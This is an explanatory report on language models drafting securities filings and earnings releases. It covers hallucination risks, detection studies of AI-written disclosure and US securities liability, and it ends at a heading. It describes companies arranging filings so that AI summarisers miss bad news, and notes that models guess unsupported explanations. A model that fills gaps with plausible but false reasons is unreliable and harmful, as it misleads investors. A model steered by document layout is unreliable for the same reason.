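# Accuracy and liability when language models draft securities filings and earnings communications

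## The documents, the people who answer for them, and how a language model drafts them

Public companies in the United States report their results every three months. They file formal reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates company disclosure, and also communicate with investors directly through press releases, conference calls, slides and letters. Staff in finance, legal and investor relations have long written these texts by revising the previous period's version. Some companies now have a language model write the first draft. A language model is an AI system that writes text by predicting likely next words; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A model can write a readable draft in minutes, but it can also hallucinate, which means it produces a statement that is false or that its source material does not support. A company that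 publishes such a statement can be liable under securities law just as if an employee had made the mistake.

According to the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a proposal to change the reporting calendar, 5,976 companies that filed annual reports in 2024 must also report quarterly. About 4,300 of them had securities listed on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange.

### What a company publishes

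Form 10-K is the annual report. Form 10-Q is a shorter report on each of the first three quarters, and the 10-K covers the fourth. Both contain financial statements with notes and management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), in which management explains the results. A 10-Q also covers market risk, legal proceedings and any material change in the company's risk factors. A change is material if it is important enough that a reasonable investor would probably take it into account. Form 8-K is for single events, such as a large acquisition or the departure of a chief executive, and is generally due within four business days.

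Outside accountants check some parts of these documents more closely than others. The annual financial statements need an audit, in which the auditor tests records, confirms balances with third parties and gives an opinion on whether the statements are fair under accounting rules. Quarterly statements need only a review, in which the auditor questions management, compares the figures with earlier periods and considers whether anything it has learned calls for a material change, but gives no opinion. The auditor reads the rest of either form, including MD&A, for material inconsistencies with the financial statements but has no duty to check each claim against the company's records. The auditor should therefore notice a wrong revenue figure in MD&A, because it conflicts with the income statement, but may miss a claim that credits the growth to the wrong product line if nothing in the financial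 statements contradicts it.

| Document | How it reaches the SEC | When | What an outsider must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 10-K | Filed | 60, 75 or 90 days after year-end, by company size | Audit of the financial statements; reading of the rest |
| Form 10-Q | Filed | 40 or 45 days after quarter-end | Review of the financial statements; reading of the rest |
| Form 8-K | Filed, or furnished for some items | Usually four business days after the event | Usually nothing |
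| Earnings release | Furnished with an 8-K | No duty to issue one; usually before the 10-Q or 10-K | Nothing |
| Prepared remarks on the earnings call | Often not at all | Usually within a day of the release | Nothing |
| Slides | Often furnished with the release | With the call | Nothing |
| Shareholder letter | Varies: part of the annual report, or a quarterly letter in place of a release | Yearly or quarterly | A reading if it accompanies audited statements; otherwise nothing |
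| Offering prospectus | Filed, in a registration statement | When the company sells securities | Audit of the annual statements; underwriters usually ask for more |

Companies can give a document to the SEC by filing it or furnishing it, and filed documents carry more liability. The earnings release, the press release that announces a period's results, is normally furnished. The SEC acknowledges that no independent accountant has to review it and that it need not meet the accounting requirements for interim statements. The law against fraud still applies to it, as do the rules on non-GAAP measures (figures such as adjusted earnings, which depart from standard accounting). The company can leave the earnings call out of its SEC submissions if the call takes place within 48 hours of the release, is open to the public and is announced in advance.

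These lightly checked documents strongly affect the share price. The SEC found that companies with a full set of quarterly reports issued an earnings release alongside 75% of their quarterly and annual filings (92% at larger companies and 56% at smaller ones). It also cites a 2009 study by Edward Li and K. Ramesh that found no significant market reaction to a 10-Q when a release had come out first. By then, investors had already traded on the numbers. Other research the agency cites suggests that companies use a more optimistic tone in releases than in MD&A.

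A prospectus, the document a company gives to buyers of new securities, gets more scrutiny because the banks that sell the securities want protection. They commonly ask the company's auditor for a comfort letter. The auditor can give "negative assurance" on interim figures in the letter only if it has audited or reviewed them. Negative assurance is a statement that nothing has come to the auditor's attention to suggest the figures are wrong. The SEC notes that the auditor can give the same assurance about later changes only up to 135 days after the end of the last period it audited or reviewed.

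### The reporting calendar in 2026

As of December 2026, public companies must still file three 10-Qs and one 10-K a year, as they have since 1970. The 10-Q is due 40 days after quarter-end for larger companies and 45 days for the rest. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of the Filer Status Framework*, a company gets 45 days if its public float (the market value of the shares that outsiders hold) is under $75 million, or if its float is under $700 million and its annual revenue is below $100 million.

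In May 2026 the SEC proposed making quarterly filing optional. A company could tick a box on its 10-K and then file a single interim report on a new Form 10-S, with the same contents as a 10-Q but covering six months. The 40- and 45-day deadlines would stay. MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* cites a tracker by the accounting professor Tzachi Zach, in which 99.5% of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the plan as of 8 August. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (24 November 2026), a group of Wharton professors still treated the plan as a proposal and argued that the SEC had overstated its benefits and understated its harms.

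Adoption would probably not end quarterly announcements. The SEC points to the UK, which dropped its quarterly requirement in 2014. By the end of 2015, fewer than 10% of companies there had stopped issuing quarterly reports. American companies that also kept reporting quarterly would publish their first- and third-quarter results in releases that no auditor has to review.

A separate proposal would change which filing deadlines apply to which companies. Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026) describes a plan to raise the threshold for the top size category from $700 million to $2 billion of public float and to exempt every company below that threshold from an auditor's attestation on its internal controls. Companies with $35 million or less in total assets would have 50 days to file a 10-Q, according to a summary on Mondaq.

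### One quarter, from the close to the call

The SEC sets only the filing deadline, and companies schedule the work before it as they see fit. The dates below illustrate one possible schedule, for a large company whose quarter ended on Wednesday 30 September 2026 and whose 10-Q was due on Monday 9 November.

For the first nine days or so, the accountants close the books. They record the last transactions, estimate costs not yet invoiced, combine the subsidiaries' accounts and produce preliminary figures. From about 9 to 16 October, the financial reporting team rolls the 10-Q forward by copying the previous document, replacing dates and figures, and rewriting the explanations with whatever reasons the business units send in. Meanwhile, investor relations drafts the release, the slides and the prepared remarks for the chief executive and chief financial officer. This week is the natural time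 to use a language model, since most of the work is turning tables and old text into new text.

Review takes the next ten days. Lawyers check the drafts for risk and for consistency with earlier statements, tax and segment finance staff check their own passages, and the auditor reviews the financial statements. The disclosure committee, a group of senior people from finance, legal and the business, meets around 21 October to decide whether the drafts are complete and correct. The committee is part of a company's disclosure controls, the procedures that get the right information to management and into SEC reports on time. Around 26 October the audit committee, made up of independent directors, discusses the results with management and the auditor.

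The company issues the release after the market closes on 27 October, holds the call the next morning, and files the 10-Q on 30 October. Nobody signs the call script, but an authorised officer and the chief financial or accounting officer sign the 10-Q, and the chief executive and chief financial officer each certify it personally. A 10-K also needs the signatures of a majority of the directors.

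Late changes are the weak point in this sequence. If the auditor's questions lead to an adjustment on 22 October, someone has to update the figure in the 10-Q, the release, the slides and the remarks, and rewrite any sentence that depends on it.

Quarterly reporting takes a lot of employee time, though estimates vary widely. In a 2019 Nasdaq survey that the SEC cites, 164 companies reported spending a median of 300 hours a quarter and an average of 853; one reported 20,000. The companies chose whether to respond, and Nasdaq gave no information about their size, so the figures are a better guide to the range than to the typical company. A respondent to a Society for Corporate Governance survey described a dedicated team of five, eight internal reviewers and a disclosure committee of 13. Drafting is only part of the reporting work, so a faster first draft can save only some of the time.

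### How a language model produces a draft

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software converts the scores into probabilities and selects one token, and the process starts again with that token added to the text. If z<sub>i</sub> is the score of token i, its probability is

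p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting. At a low temperature the model picks the highest-scoring token almost every time; at a higher one its choices vary more. The scores depend on billions of numerical weights. Developers first adjust these so that the model predicts the next token across a vast body of text, and then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that human raters or automatic tests score well.

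In an invented example, a company asks a language model to draft the revenue paragraph of its MD&A. The prompt, the text the model receives, contains last quarter's paragraph, a table of new figures and an instruction to follow last quarter's style. The old paragraph attributes an 8% rise in revenue to higher volumes in Europe. The new table shows revenue of $437 million, up from $421 million a year earlier. The model writes: "Revenue increased 4% to $437 million, driven by higher volumes in Europe."

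The first half of the sentence is right, since 437 divided by 421 is about 1.038. The table has no information about Europe. That part came from the old paragraph, and the sentence is false if this quarter's growth came from a price rise. A reader cannot tell from the wording which half is reliable, because the same process produced both.

Several things push the model toward such a sentence. In published filings, "driven by" is followed by a reason, and hardly ever by an admission that the writer doesn't have one, so the model is likely to continue with a reason. Last quarter's text makes one particular reason even more likely. Later training can teach a model to leave a gap or ask a question, but it can also encourage guessing if the scoring treats a blank as no better than a wrong answer. Lowering the temperature makes the output more repeatable but doesn't solve the problem, because the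 most probable sentence may be false.

Newer systems can open a spreadsheet and run a short program to calculate a percentage, which prevents many arithmetic errors. This does less to prevent them from using the wrong period or unit, such as the year to date instead of the quarter, or millions instead of thousands. It doesn't help them explain why a result changed if no file records the cause.

Reusing old text also repeats outdated facts. Gibson Dunn's *Observations and Considerations on 2025 Form 10-Ks* (2026) warns of a growing number of lawsuits over risk factors that present a risk as hypothetical when it has already materialised. Its clearest example is tariffs, which went from a possibility to an actual cost during 2025, after many companies had written the Business section of their previous 10-K. People who copy last year's report forward make this mistake too, but an employee may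 remember that the tariffs took effect. A model with only last year's 10-K in its prompt will probably still write that tariffs "could" affect the company.

### Retrieval

The usual remedy is retrieval, which means giving the model source documents so that it does not have to rely on patterns from its training. Staff can paste a few short documents into the prompt. For a large collection, software splits the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The software converts the request the same way, finds the passages whose embeddings are closest and adds them to the prompt with an instruction to use only those. Many systems also use keyword search, or let the model run several searches and read the results before it writes.

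Retrieval makes a false sentence less likely and easier to find, because the model can cite the source passage for each claim. The citation helps only if someone checks it, since a model can cite a real passage that does not support the claim.

Company reports are also hard to search this way. The liquidity paragraph in the third-quarter report may differ from last year's by four numbers and a date, so the two have nearly identical embeddings, and the software may return the wrong year. It may also return a superseded draft from the same folder, and a table separated from its heading can lose the words "in thousands". Labelling each passage with its period and version, and filtering on those labels before the search, prevents many of these errors, but it doesn't help when the source is missing. If the real reason for the invented company's growth is in a regional sales manager's email that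 nobody has added to the collection, the model still has the old paragraph to work from and may well write the same sentence about Europe.

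## How much corporate disclosure is written with language models, and how it changes the text

Outsiders rarely know whether a model wrote a particular paragraph of an MD&A. According to Maurer's autumn 2025 Wall Street Journal article, *AI Is Co-Writing Financial Reports. Here’s Why That Matters*, public companies must disclose their use of AI when it is material to the business, but no rule specifically requires them to tell investors whether it helped write a report.

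The evidence comes from executives and staff who describe their own practice and from researchers who run detection software on published documents. Surveys usually count the people or companies that use AI, sometimes for any task, while detectors estimate how much of the published text a model wrote. A company whose staff rewrite a model's early drafts can therefore count as a user in every survey even if detectors find little model-written text in its documents.

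### What companies and their staff report

ON Semiconductor, an Arizona maker of chip components, has given one of the more detailed accounts. Its chief financial officer, Thad Trent, told Maurer that the company had used AI more for drafting over the past year, especially in sections with few numbers. The company used to generate one paragraph at a time and was starting to generate whole sections of the MD&A. The regulatory reporting manager was editing the drafts less and less, which could mean that they had improved or that the manager had come to trust them. The time between closing the books and reporting results fell from ten days to about eight, and Trent planned to reach six within a year. AI drafting was not the only reason for the reduction, because the company also uses AI to find the information behind journal entries.

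Hewlett Packard Enterprise had not gone as far. Its chief financial officer, Marie Myers, said the company was preparing to produce a first draft of its financial statements with its own language model, possibly for the quarter ending in January 2026. She hoped AI would eventually write both the financial and non-financial parts of its SEC filings, with people checking them. At the time, the company was using AI to predict analysts' questions and study the tone of its executives' answers. *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025), a summary for New York's society of accountants, later incorrectly described both companies as already generating first drafts of their filings.

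David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, has said that AI could complete 95% of an S-1, the registration statement a company files before going public, in a few minutes. He was describing what the tools can do, so his estimate doesn't show how many companies use them to prepare an S-1.

The poll that comes closest to the question was an informal one that Financial Executives International, an association of senior finance staff, took at an event in April 2025. It asked attendees about generative AI, which includes language models. Maurer reports that 28% said they used it to help prepare external reporting such as 10-Ks, 16% said they used it extensively and 57% did not use it at all. The shares add up to 101%, so they appear to be separate answers with some rounding, which would put total use at a little over 40%. The respondents were whoever attended, and the article doesn't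 give their number or the size of their employers.

Surveys of investor relations staff produce higher figures, but they ask about AI use more broadly. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* reports that nearly 60% of practitioners used AI in their workflow, according to a 2025 survey by the National Investor Relations Institute (NIRI), the American professional body, and the University of Florida. That could include work investors never see, such as summarising analysts' notes. NIRI shares the full results only with its members, so outsiders can't check the number of respondents or the wording of the question. Pondel (2025), in *AI in IR*, an article by a communications consultant who worked on the university's survey, reports that 91% of respondents worried about accuracy or bias and 82% about the handling of material non-public information. Only 25.4%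 of companies had provided any AI training in the previous two years.

Profundcom's *Why Distrust May Inhibit Skyrocketing AI Adoption At IR Teams* reports that 51% of respondents to a Nasdaq survey had built AI into their work, and that 70% of those users employed it to prepare for earnings, including scripts and question-and-answer support. That is about 36% of all respondents, but the share who draft scripts with AI may be lower because some may use it only to rehearse questions.

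The surveys don't agree on the trend either. Irwin, which sells software to investor relations teams, collected 223 responses for its 2026 report. Profundcom's *IR Teams’ AI Use Jumps From 6% to 42% in a Year* says the report found that adoption rose from 6% to 42% in twelve months. NIRI's figure for 2025 was about ten times Irwin's initial 6%, a gap that must come from different questions or different respondents. Adoption is probably rising, but none of these numbers can be used as the share of companies that draft disclosure with a model.

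### What detection studies find

A detector is usually a model trained on examples of human and machine writing. It can label human text as machine-written (a false positive) or miss machine text (a false negative). Financial disclosure is difficult for detectors because so much of it is formulaic, so the accounting researchers Blankespoor, deHaan and Li first tested a commercial detector on disclosures. It reliably detected even very small amounts of AI writing in realistic samples.

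They then ran it on companies' earnings releases, prepared remarks, risk factors, MD&As and filings for initial public offerings through 2024. All five contained a statistically significant amount of AI text. The share was as high as 4.5% of new text in 2024, a figure CommPRO also cites. Embark, an accounting consultancy, says the study was published in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2026.

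The 4.5% figure covers only new sentences, and much of a 10-K repeats the previous year's, so the model-written share of the whole document is smaller. The figure is also an average, so it doesn't show how use is spread across companies. About one company in twenty could be letting a model write nearly everything new, or most companies could be accepting an occasional sentence from one.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, arrived at much higher figures for corporate press releases. By September 2024, they estimated, language models had generated or substantially modified 23.8% of sentences on the distribution service Newswire and 16.5% on PRNewswire. Their method doesn't judge individual documents. It compares the wording of a large collection with two reference distributions: P, from text that people wrote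 before ChatGPT, and Q, from similar text that the researchers had a model write. If x<sub>i</sub> is a sentence and α is the share of sentences that come from a model, the method looks for the α that maximises

L(α) = Σ<sub>i</sub> log[(1 − α) P(x<sub>i</sub>) + α Q(x<sub>i</sub>)]

In other words, it finds the mixture of human and machine writing that best explains the wording of the whole collection.

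To check their method, Liang and colleagues mixed old press releases with machine-written ones in known proportions. When the mix contained no machine text, the method estimated 2.3% for Newswire and 2.9% for PRNewswire. When it contained 20%, the estimates were 22.6% and 22.7%. The method therefore overestimates by two or three percentage points, and correcting for this lowers the September 2024 estimates to about 21% for Newswire and 13% for PRNewswire. The method can also underestimate, by an amount that is harder to measure, because it can't reliably detect machine text that people have edited heavily or the output of models that imitate human writing well. For this reason, the researchers suggest treating their results as a lower bound.

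Even 13% is about three times 4.5%, probably mainly because the documents differ. The wire services carry product launches, new hires, partnerships and other announcements from all sorts of companies, and many of these are never reviewed by a disclosure committee or an auditor. Earnings releases and SEC filings come from public companies, which have lawyers and more to lose from a bad sentence. Heavier review also brings more editing, which removes the traces that a detector needs. The evidence on company size fits this explanation. PRNewswire, where the estimate is lower, generally serves larger corporations, and in job advertisements the same researchers found much more AI text at small, young firms. Subject matter explains less of the gap. Releases about business and money on PRNewswire contained an estimated 14.0% in late 2023, not far below the 16.8% for science and technology.

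Some of the gap comes from counting methods, because Liang and colleagues include text that a model substantially modified and do not subtract the false-positive baseline from their headline number. But the 4.5% is a share of new text, and measuring AI writing against whole filings would lower it and widen the gap.

For press releases, too, surveys and detectors can give very different figures without contradicting each other. In a 2025 PR Newswire survey of nearly 1,000 communications professionals, 57% said they use generative AI for some component of a release (HispanicAd, *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases*, 2025). If over half of professionals let a model write a quarter or a third of the words in their releases, around 15% of the text overall would be machine-written.

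Analysts' research reports contain far less detectable AI text. In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), the commercial detector Pangram found AI-generated parts in 105 of 32,516 reports from 2023 and 2024, or about 0.3% of reports (not of text). The researchers chose a detector that rarely mislabels human writing as AI-generated, because false positives would harm their analysis more than missed cases, so they will have missed some.

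Earnings calls provide the clearest evidence that detectors pick up actual use of language models. Irons (2025), in the Georgia Tech dissertation *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, applied two commercial detectors to calls from around the release of GPT-4 in early 2023. AI-like text rose significantly in prepared remarks, which staff can draft with a model beforehand, but not in managers' answers to questions. A general change in business vocabulary would have shown up in both, since the same people were speaking about the same quarter. As in the job advertisements, smaller and younger companies used more AI-like text.

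All of this detection evidence stops in 2024. For 2025 and 2026, the surveys and accounts from executives such as Trent suggest growth but don't measure the share of published text written with language models. The flattening that Liang and colleagues saw after December 2023 is weak evidence that use has levelled off. They note that newer models may write text that is harder to distinguish from a person's. If so, a detector's estimate could stay stable while it misses more each year.

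### Whether investors learn more or less from the text

Researchers disagree about how AI drafting affects the value of a disclosure. Niccolò Marcarini of Cattolica University in Milan and Giulia Redigolo analysed more than 5 million sentences from the risk factors of US companies. Redigolo discusses the work in *From progress to loss*, a podcast from the Spanish business school Esade. Her written summary, Esade's *When AI writes risk*, reports that sections with more AI involvement were shorter and easier to read, but also more standardised, more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company. After those filings, trading volume was lower, prices reacted less, and new information took longer to be reflected in prices.

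*More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls, reports nearly the opposite. AI-generated language was associated with larger share-price responses to earnings releases, smaller errors in analysts' forecasts and narrower bid-ask spreads. The spread, the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share, tends to narrow when traders worry less that others know more than they do. AI text was more positive in tone, but managers with stronger incentives to mislead the market relied on it less.

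| Study | Text | Result | Basis for a causal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esade | Risk factors, 2019–2024 | Less specific text, lower volume, weaker and slower price reaction | Launch of ChatGPT as a dividing line; filings with more and less AI text compared |
| *More Than Human* | Earnings calls, 2015–2024 | Larger price response, tighter spreads, smaller forecast errors | Instrumental variables |
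| Irons | Earnings calls, around early 2023 | Tone of AI-like text moves returns less than tone of other text | Comparison of AI-like and other text |

The Esade result is more open to other explanations. Every company got access to ChatGPT on the same day in November 2022, so comparing the years before and after can't separate the effect of AI from other changes, such as higher interest rates. Comparing companies that used more AI with those that used less is also difficult, because companies chose how much to use. A company with nothing new to report about its risks may be more likely to have a model write the section, and its filing would have moved the market very little anyway. Risk factors are also part of a much longer document, often filed after the earnings release, so the market reaction in the minutes after filing reflects more than that section.

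Redigolo and Marcarini's finding of 38% more AI-generated sentences after the launch is also easy to misread, because the rise is relative to the starting level. That level can't have been zero, and it presumably consisted mostly of human sentences that the software misjudged. If it was 3% of sentences, for example, a 38% rise would take it to about 4%.

*More Than Human* uses a stronger design, based on an instrumental variable. An instrumental variable changes how much AI a company uses and can affect the outcome only through that use. If, say, a technical accident had given some companies a drafting tool earlier than others, a researcher could attribute later differences in price reactions to the tool rather than to the kind of company that wanted it. Researchers can test whether the instrument shifts AI use, but they can't prove from data that it affects share prices only through AI use,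 so the causal claim depends on the argument for that assumption.

Detection errors may also distort these comparisons. Detectors respond to style and can mistake templated human writing for a model's. A finding that AI-written risk factors are generic would then be partly circular, because detectors tend to flag generic sections. Earnings calls could have the same problem, since a company with skilled speechwriters might score high on AI language and also communicate well. Researchers can check for this with data from before 2022, when hardly any company had a capable language model. If text resembling AI writing was already associated with the same market reactions in those years, the reactions have some other cause.

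Document type can't fully explain why the studies disagree, since Irons also studied earnings calls and reached a more negative conclusion than *More Than Human*. But the two measure different things. Irons measured how closely share returns follow the tone of the text and found a weaker link for AI-like passages, which were on average more positive, less uncertain and more forward-looking than the rest. Investors could reasonably discount positive wording they suspect a machine wrote and still learn more from a better-organised call.

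The effect probably also depends on what the model replaces. *More Than Human* found greater benefits where the chief executive's own style was less clear or less consistent in tone, and a model can fix unclear prose without knowing anything new about the business. But when a model polishes last year's risk factor, it can still leave out the new risk, as in the tariff example. This explanation fits the results, though neither study tested it.

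Neither study checked whether the statements were true. Smaller forecast errors are mildly reassuring, since analysts who relied on false explanations should forecast worse. A strong price response is not reassuring, because a fluent but wrong explanation can move a share price as much as a correct one.

Redigolo and Marcarini found more retail trading around filings with more AI text, but no clear decline in how efficiently prices reflect information overall. Redigolo suggests that professional investors use other sources to make up for a thin risk section, while individuals are more likely to take it at face value.

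### Writing for machine readers

Investors have also started to read filings with language models. The law firm Cooley's *How Institutional Investors Are Using AI for Investment Decisions* summarises a survey in which 60% of respondents said they use AI to extract figures from company filings, 58% to summarise MD&A and risk factors, and 48% to find places where the narrative doesn't fit the financial statements. Such a search would turn up a sentence that nobody updated after a late adjustment. Gartner's *AI Is Leading CFOs to Spend More Time on Investor Relations* (2026) reports that at least 35% of 146 chief financial officers surveyed in late 2025 noted an increase in the volume, frequency and time sensitivity of investor communications. Gartner attributes this to investors' AI tools and recommends that companies consider buying their own.

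Some of the resulting advice would improve a release for any reader. In *10 AI-Friendly Drafting Pointers for Earnings Release Drafters*, written for Cooley, Romanek tells companies to use the same term for the same thing, to give key figures in both text and tables, and to replace "we expect growth to continue" with a range, a period and the assumptions behind it. He also advises tagging figures consistently in XBRL, the machine-readable format of SEC filings, and keeping call scripts from sounding robotic. Repeating figures adds work when one changes late.

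Companies adapted their wording to software well before ChatGPT. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) compared filings from before and after 2011, when Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that count as negative in financial writing, which programs could then use to score the tone of filings. After the list came out, companies whose filings attracted many machine readers avoided the listed words more than companies with few machine readers did, relative to words that only dictionaries for human readers class as negative. In a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the researchers add that managers at companies with more expected machine readers also sounded more positive and excited on calls.

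Keren Bar-Hava, an accounting professor at the Hebrew University, argues that the same pressure now shapes the MD&A. In *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, she describes asking ChatGPT and Gemini to score 80 MD&As from 20 large American companies between 2021 and 2024 on how far the text seemed optimised for machines and how manipulative its tone seemed. By 2024, over 60% of the companies scored high on both, and those with losses or worsening cash flow scored higher on manipulation. That last result is partly built in, because upbeat language despite poor results raises the manipulation score. The signs of machine optimisation, such as structured formatting and an impersonal tone, are also found in text carefully drafted by a lawyer.

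Companies can influence machine readers by means other than tone. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. The article doesn't name the companies, so it is unclear how common this is. It also describes a class taught by Bradford Levy at the University of Chicago, in which students rearrange the paragraphs of a 10-K without changing a word. Some models then give a more favourable reading because they give less weight to the middle of a long document. Every sentence remains as accurate as before, but an investor who reads only the model's summary may not learn about a lost customer, for example. Other students practise undoing the bias, so investors who expect the tactic can take steps to counter it.

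Companies can also disclose less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* proposes that errors by AI tools make it easier for a company to hide that it has withheld information. When a tool returns nothing on a topic, or something false, its user can't be sure whether the company left the topic out or the tool made a mistake. Users also discount what the tool does report, which reduces the benefit of disclosing more. After ChatGPT launched, companies whose disclosures AI tools process more heavily did cut back on voluntary disclosure. Investors processed the remaining disclosures faster, but the researchers found no evidence of a net gain in information quality.

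Researchers can rarely observe what managers believe about who is reading, so these companies may have changed their behaviour for other reasons. *Corporate Communication with AI-Equipped Investors* addresses this problem with a randomised trial of 4,049 listed companies in China, where managers answer investors' typed questions at online earnings conferences. The researchers keep the content the same and vary only whether the questions appear to come from a person or an AI agent, so any difference in the answers comes from what managers believe about the questioner.

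## Who is liable for a false statement, document by document

Liability for a false statement depends on which document contains it, who published it, and what they knew or should have checked, regardless of whether a person or a model drafted it.

Suppose a company's operations brought in $124 million of cash in the nine months to 30 September, down from $131 million a year earlier. A draft swaps two digits, giving $142 million. The wrong figure goes into the earnings release, the chief financial officer's script and the MD&A of the 10-Q, but the 10-Q's cash flow statement has the right one. Two weeks later the company sells 5 million new shares at $40 each under a new registration statement that incorporates the 10-Q, which makes the quarterly report legally part of the offering document. The company then publishes a correction, and the shares fall.

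### Whether the error is material

Almost every claim requires a material error. The U.S. Supreme Court set the test in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a case about a proxy statement, the document that asks shareholders for their votes. An omitted fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders would give it real weight when they vote or, put another way, that disclosing it would have significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected the lower court's test, which asked only whether a shareholder *might* consider the fact important, because managers afraid of being sued over minor omissions would bury shareholders in trivial detail. According to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality*, John White, a former head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, told an SEC advisory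 committee in March 2024 that this was still the law and stressed that the word is "would", not "could".

In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the materiality test to securities fraud. Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, and then agreed to a merger. The company argued that talks could not be material until the parties had agreed on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its likely size. It also rejected the lower court's view that a false denial makes the denied fact material. A false statement about an immaterial fact therefore does not make a company liable for securities fraud.

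Accountants often treat an error below 5% as immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) allows this threshold as a first step but not as the sole basis for a conclusion. A smaller error can be material if it hides a change in trend, turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, keeps the company within its loan covenants or triggers a bonus. The bulletin gives the staff's view and is not a rule, though courts find it persuasive.

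The invented error is large by either approach. It overstates cash flow by $18 million, or about 14.5%, and turns a fall of 5% into a rise of 8%. A company can also measure cash flow precisely, unlike an estimate, where some error is normal. The defendants' best argument is that the correct figure was in the same 10-Q. That argument is weaker for the release and the call if neither included the cash flow statement.

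### Fraud under Rule 10b-5

Rule 10b-5, which the SEC made under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, prohibits untrue statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. It applies to every document in the example and to spoken remarks. The SEC can enforce it, and so can investors who bought or sold, but not those who only kept their shares.

A private claimant has to prove a material misstatement or omission, scienter, a connection with a purchase or sale, reliance, economic loss, and loss causation (a causal link between the misstatement and the loss), according to the list quoted in Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rejects 'Price Inflation' Theory of Pleading and Proving Loss Causation*.

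Scienter, an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, usually decides the case. The Supreme Court has left open whether recklessness is enough, but the federal appeals courts accept a severe form of it, roughly one where the danger is so obvious that the speaker must have known of it. Since 1995 claimants have also had to set out facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter before they can demand the company's documents. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) the Supreme Court read this to mean an inference at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Swapped digits are easy to explain as an innocent mistake, but less so if someone told the chief financial officer before the call that the number was wrong.

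Reliance is easier to prove, because in *Basic* the Court let investors presume it. The reasoning is that the price of a widely traded share reflects public information, including false information, so anyone who buys at that price relies on the falsehood indirectly. In *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc.* (2014), the Court kept the presumption but let defendants rebut it before a judge allows a class action, with evidence that the statement did not affect the price. In the cash-flow case, defendants could argue that if prices reflect all public information, they should have reflected the correct figure from the day the company filed the 10-Q. Investors would answer that, if so, the shares would not have fallen when the figure was corrected.

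The false statement must have caused the investor's loss. Buyers of Dura Pharmaceuticals' shares argued that they had lost money as soon as they paid a price inflated by the company's statements about an asthma spray device. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court held that paying an inflated price is not enough by itself, because an investor who sells before the truth comes out recovers the overpayment from the next buyer.

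In a private suit under this part of the rule, only the "maker" of a statement is primarily liable for it. Under *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the maker is whoever has ultimate authority over the statement's content. The company is the maker of the release, while the script has two makers, the company and the officer who delivers it. People who control a violator can also be liable, unless they acted in good faith and did not induce the violation.

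### False statements in a share offering

The rules are much stricter when a company is selling shares. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers a registration statement that contained a material untruth when it took effect. Buyers do not need to show scienter or even carelessness. They must show reliance only if they bought after the company had published an earnings statement covering the twelve months after the registration statement took effect.

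The possible defendants are the company, everyone who signed the registration statement, every director, every underwriter (the banks that sell the shares), and experts such as the auditor for the parts they certified. The company has no defence of having been careful. Everyone else can escape by proving due diligence, and what they must prove depends on the passage:

- For an ordinary passage, the defendant must have made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe the text was true.
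- For a passage that rests on someone else's expert authority, such as audited accounts, it is enough that the defendant had no reasonable grounds to think it false, and did not think so.

The statute defines reasonable as what a prudent person would require "in the management of his own property".

Under SEC rules, an auditor's review of quarterly figures does not count as an expert's certification, so the directors and banks in the example cannot treat the third-quarter cash flow as the auditor's responsibility and must show that they investigated it. For a bank, a comfort letter in which the auditor has matched the figure to the company's records is good evidence, but it is not conclusive. In the WorldCom litigation in 2004, a New York federal judge refused to dismiss claims against underwriters who had relied on audited accounts and comfort letters, because a jury could find that they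 had ignored warning signs. In *Escott v. BarChris Construction* (1968), the court held an outside director liable who had joined the board about a month before the offering and relied on what colleagues told him about the company.

Outside directors are generally liable only for the share of damages that matches their fault, unless they knew of the falsehood. Other defendants can each be liable for the full amount, though an underwriter's liability is normally capped at the total price of the shares it underwrote.

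Section 12(a)(2) covers false statements in a prospectus or in oral communications connected with one. A buyer can sue whoever sold the shares, which can include the company as well as the bank. The seller is not liable if it proves that it did not know of the error and could not have found it with reasonable care. The company can use this defence too, which it cannot do under Section 11. A successful buyer returns the shares and receives the price paid plus interest, less any dividends, or receives damages if it no longer owns the shares. The seller can deduct any part of the fall in the share price that it proves had another cause.

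Both claims expire one year after the buyer discovered the error or should have discovered it, and in any case no later than three years after the public offering (Section 11) or the sale (Section 12(a)(2)).

### Filed and furnished documents

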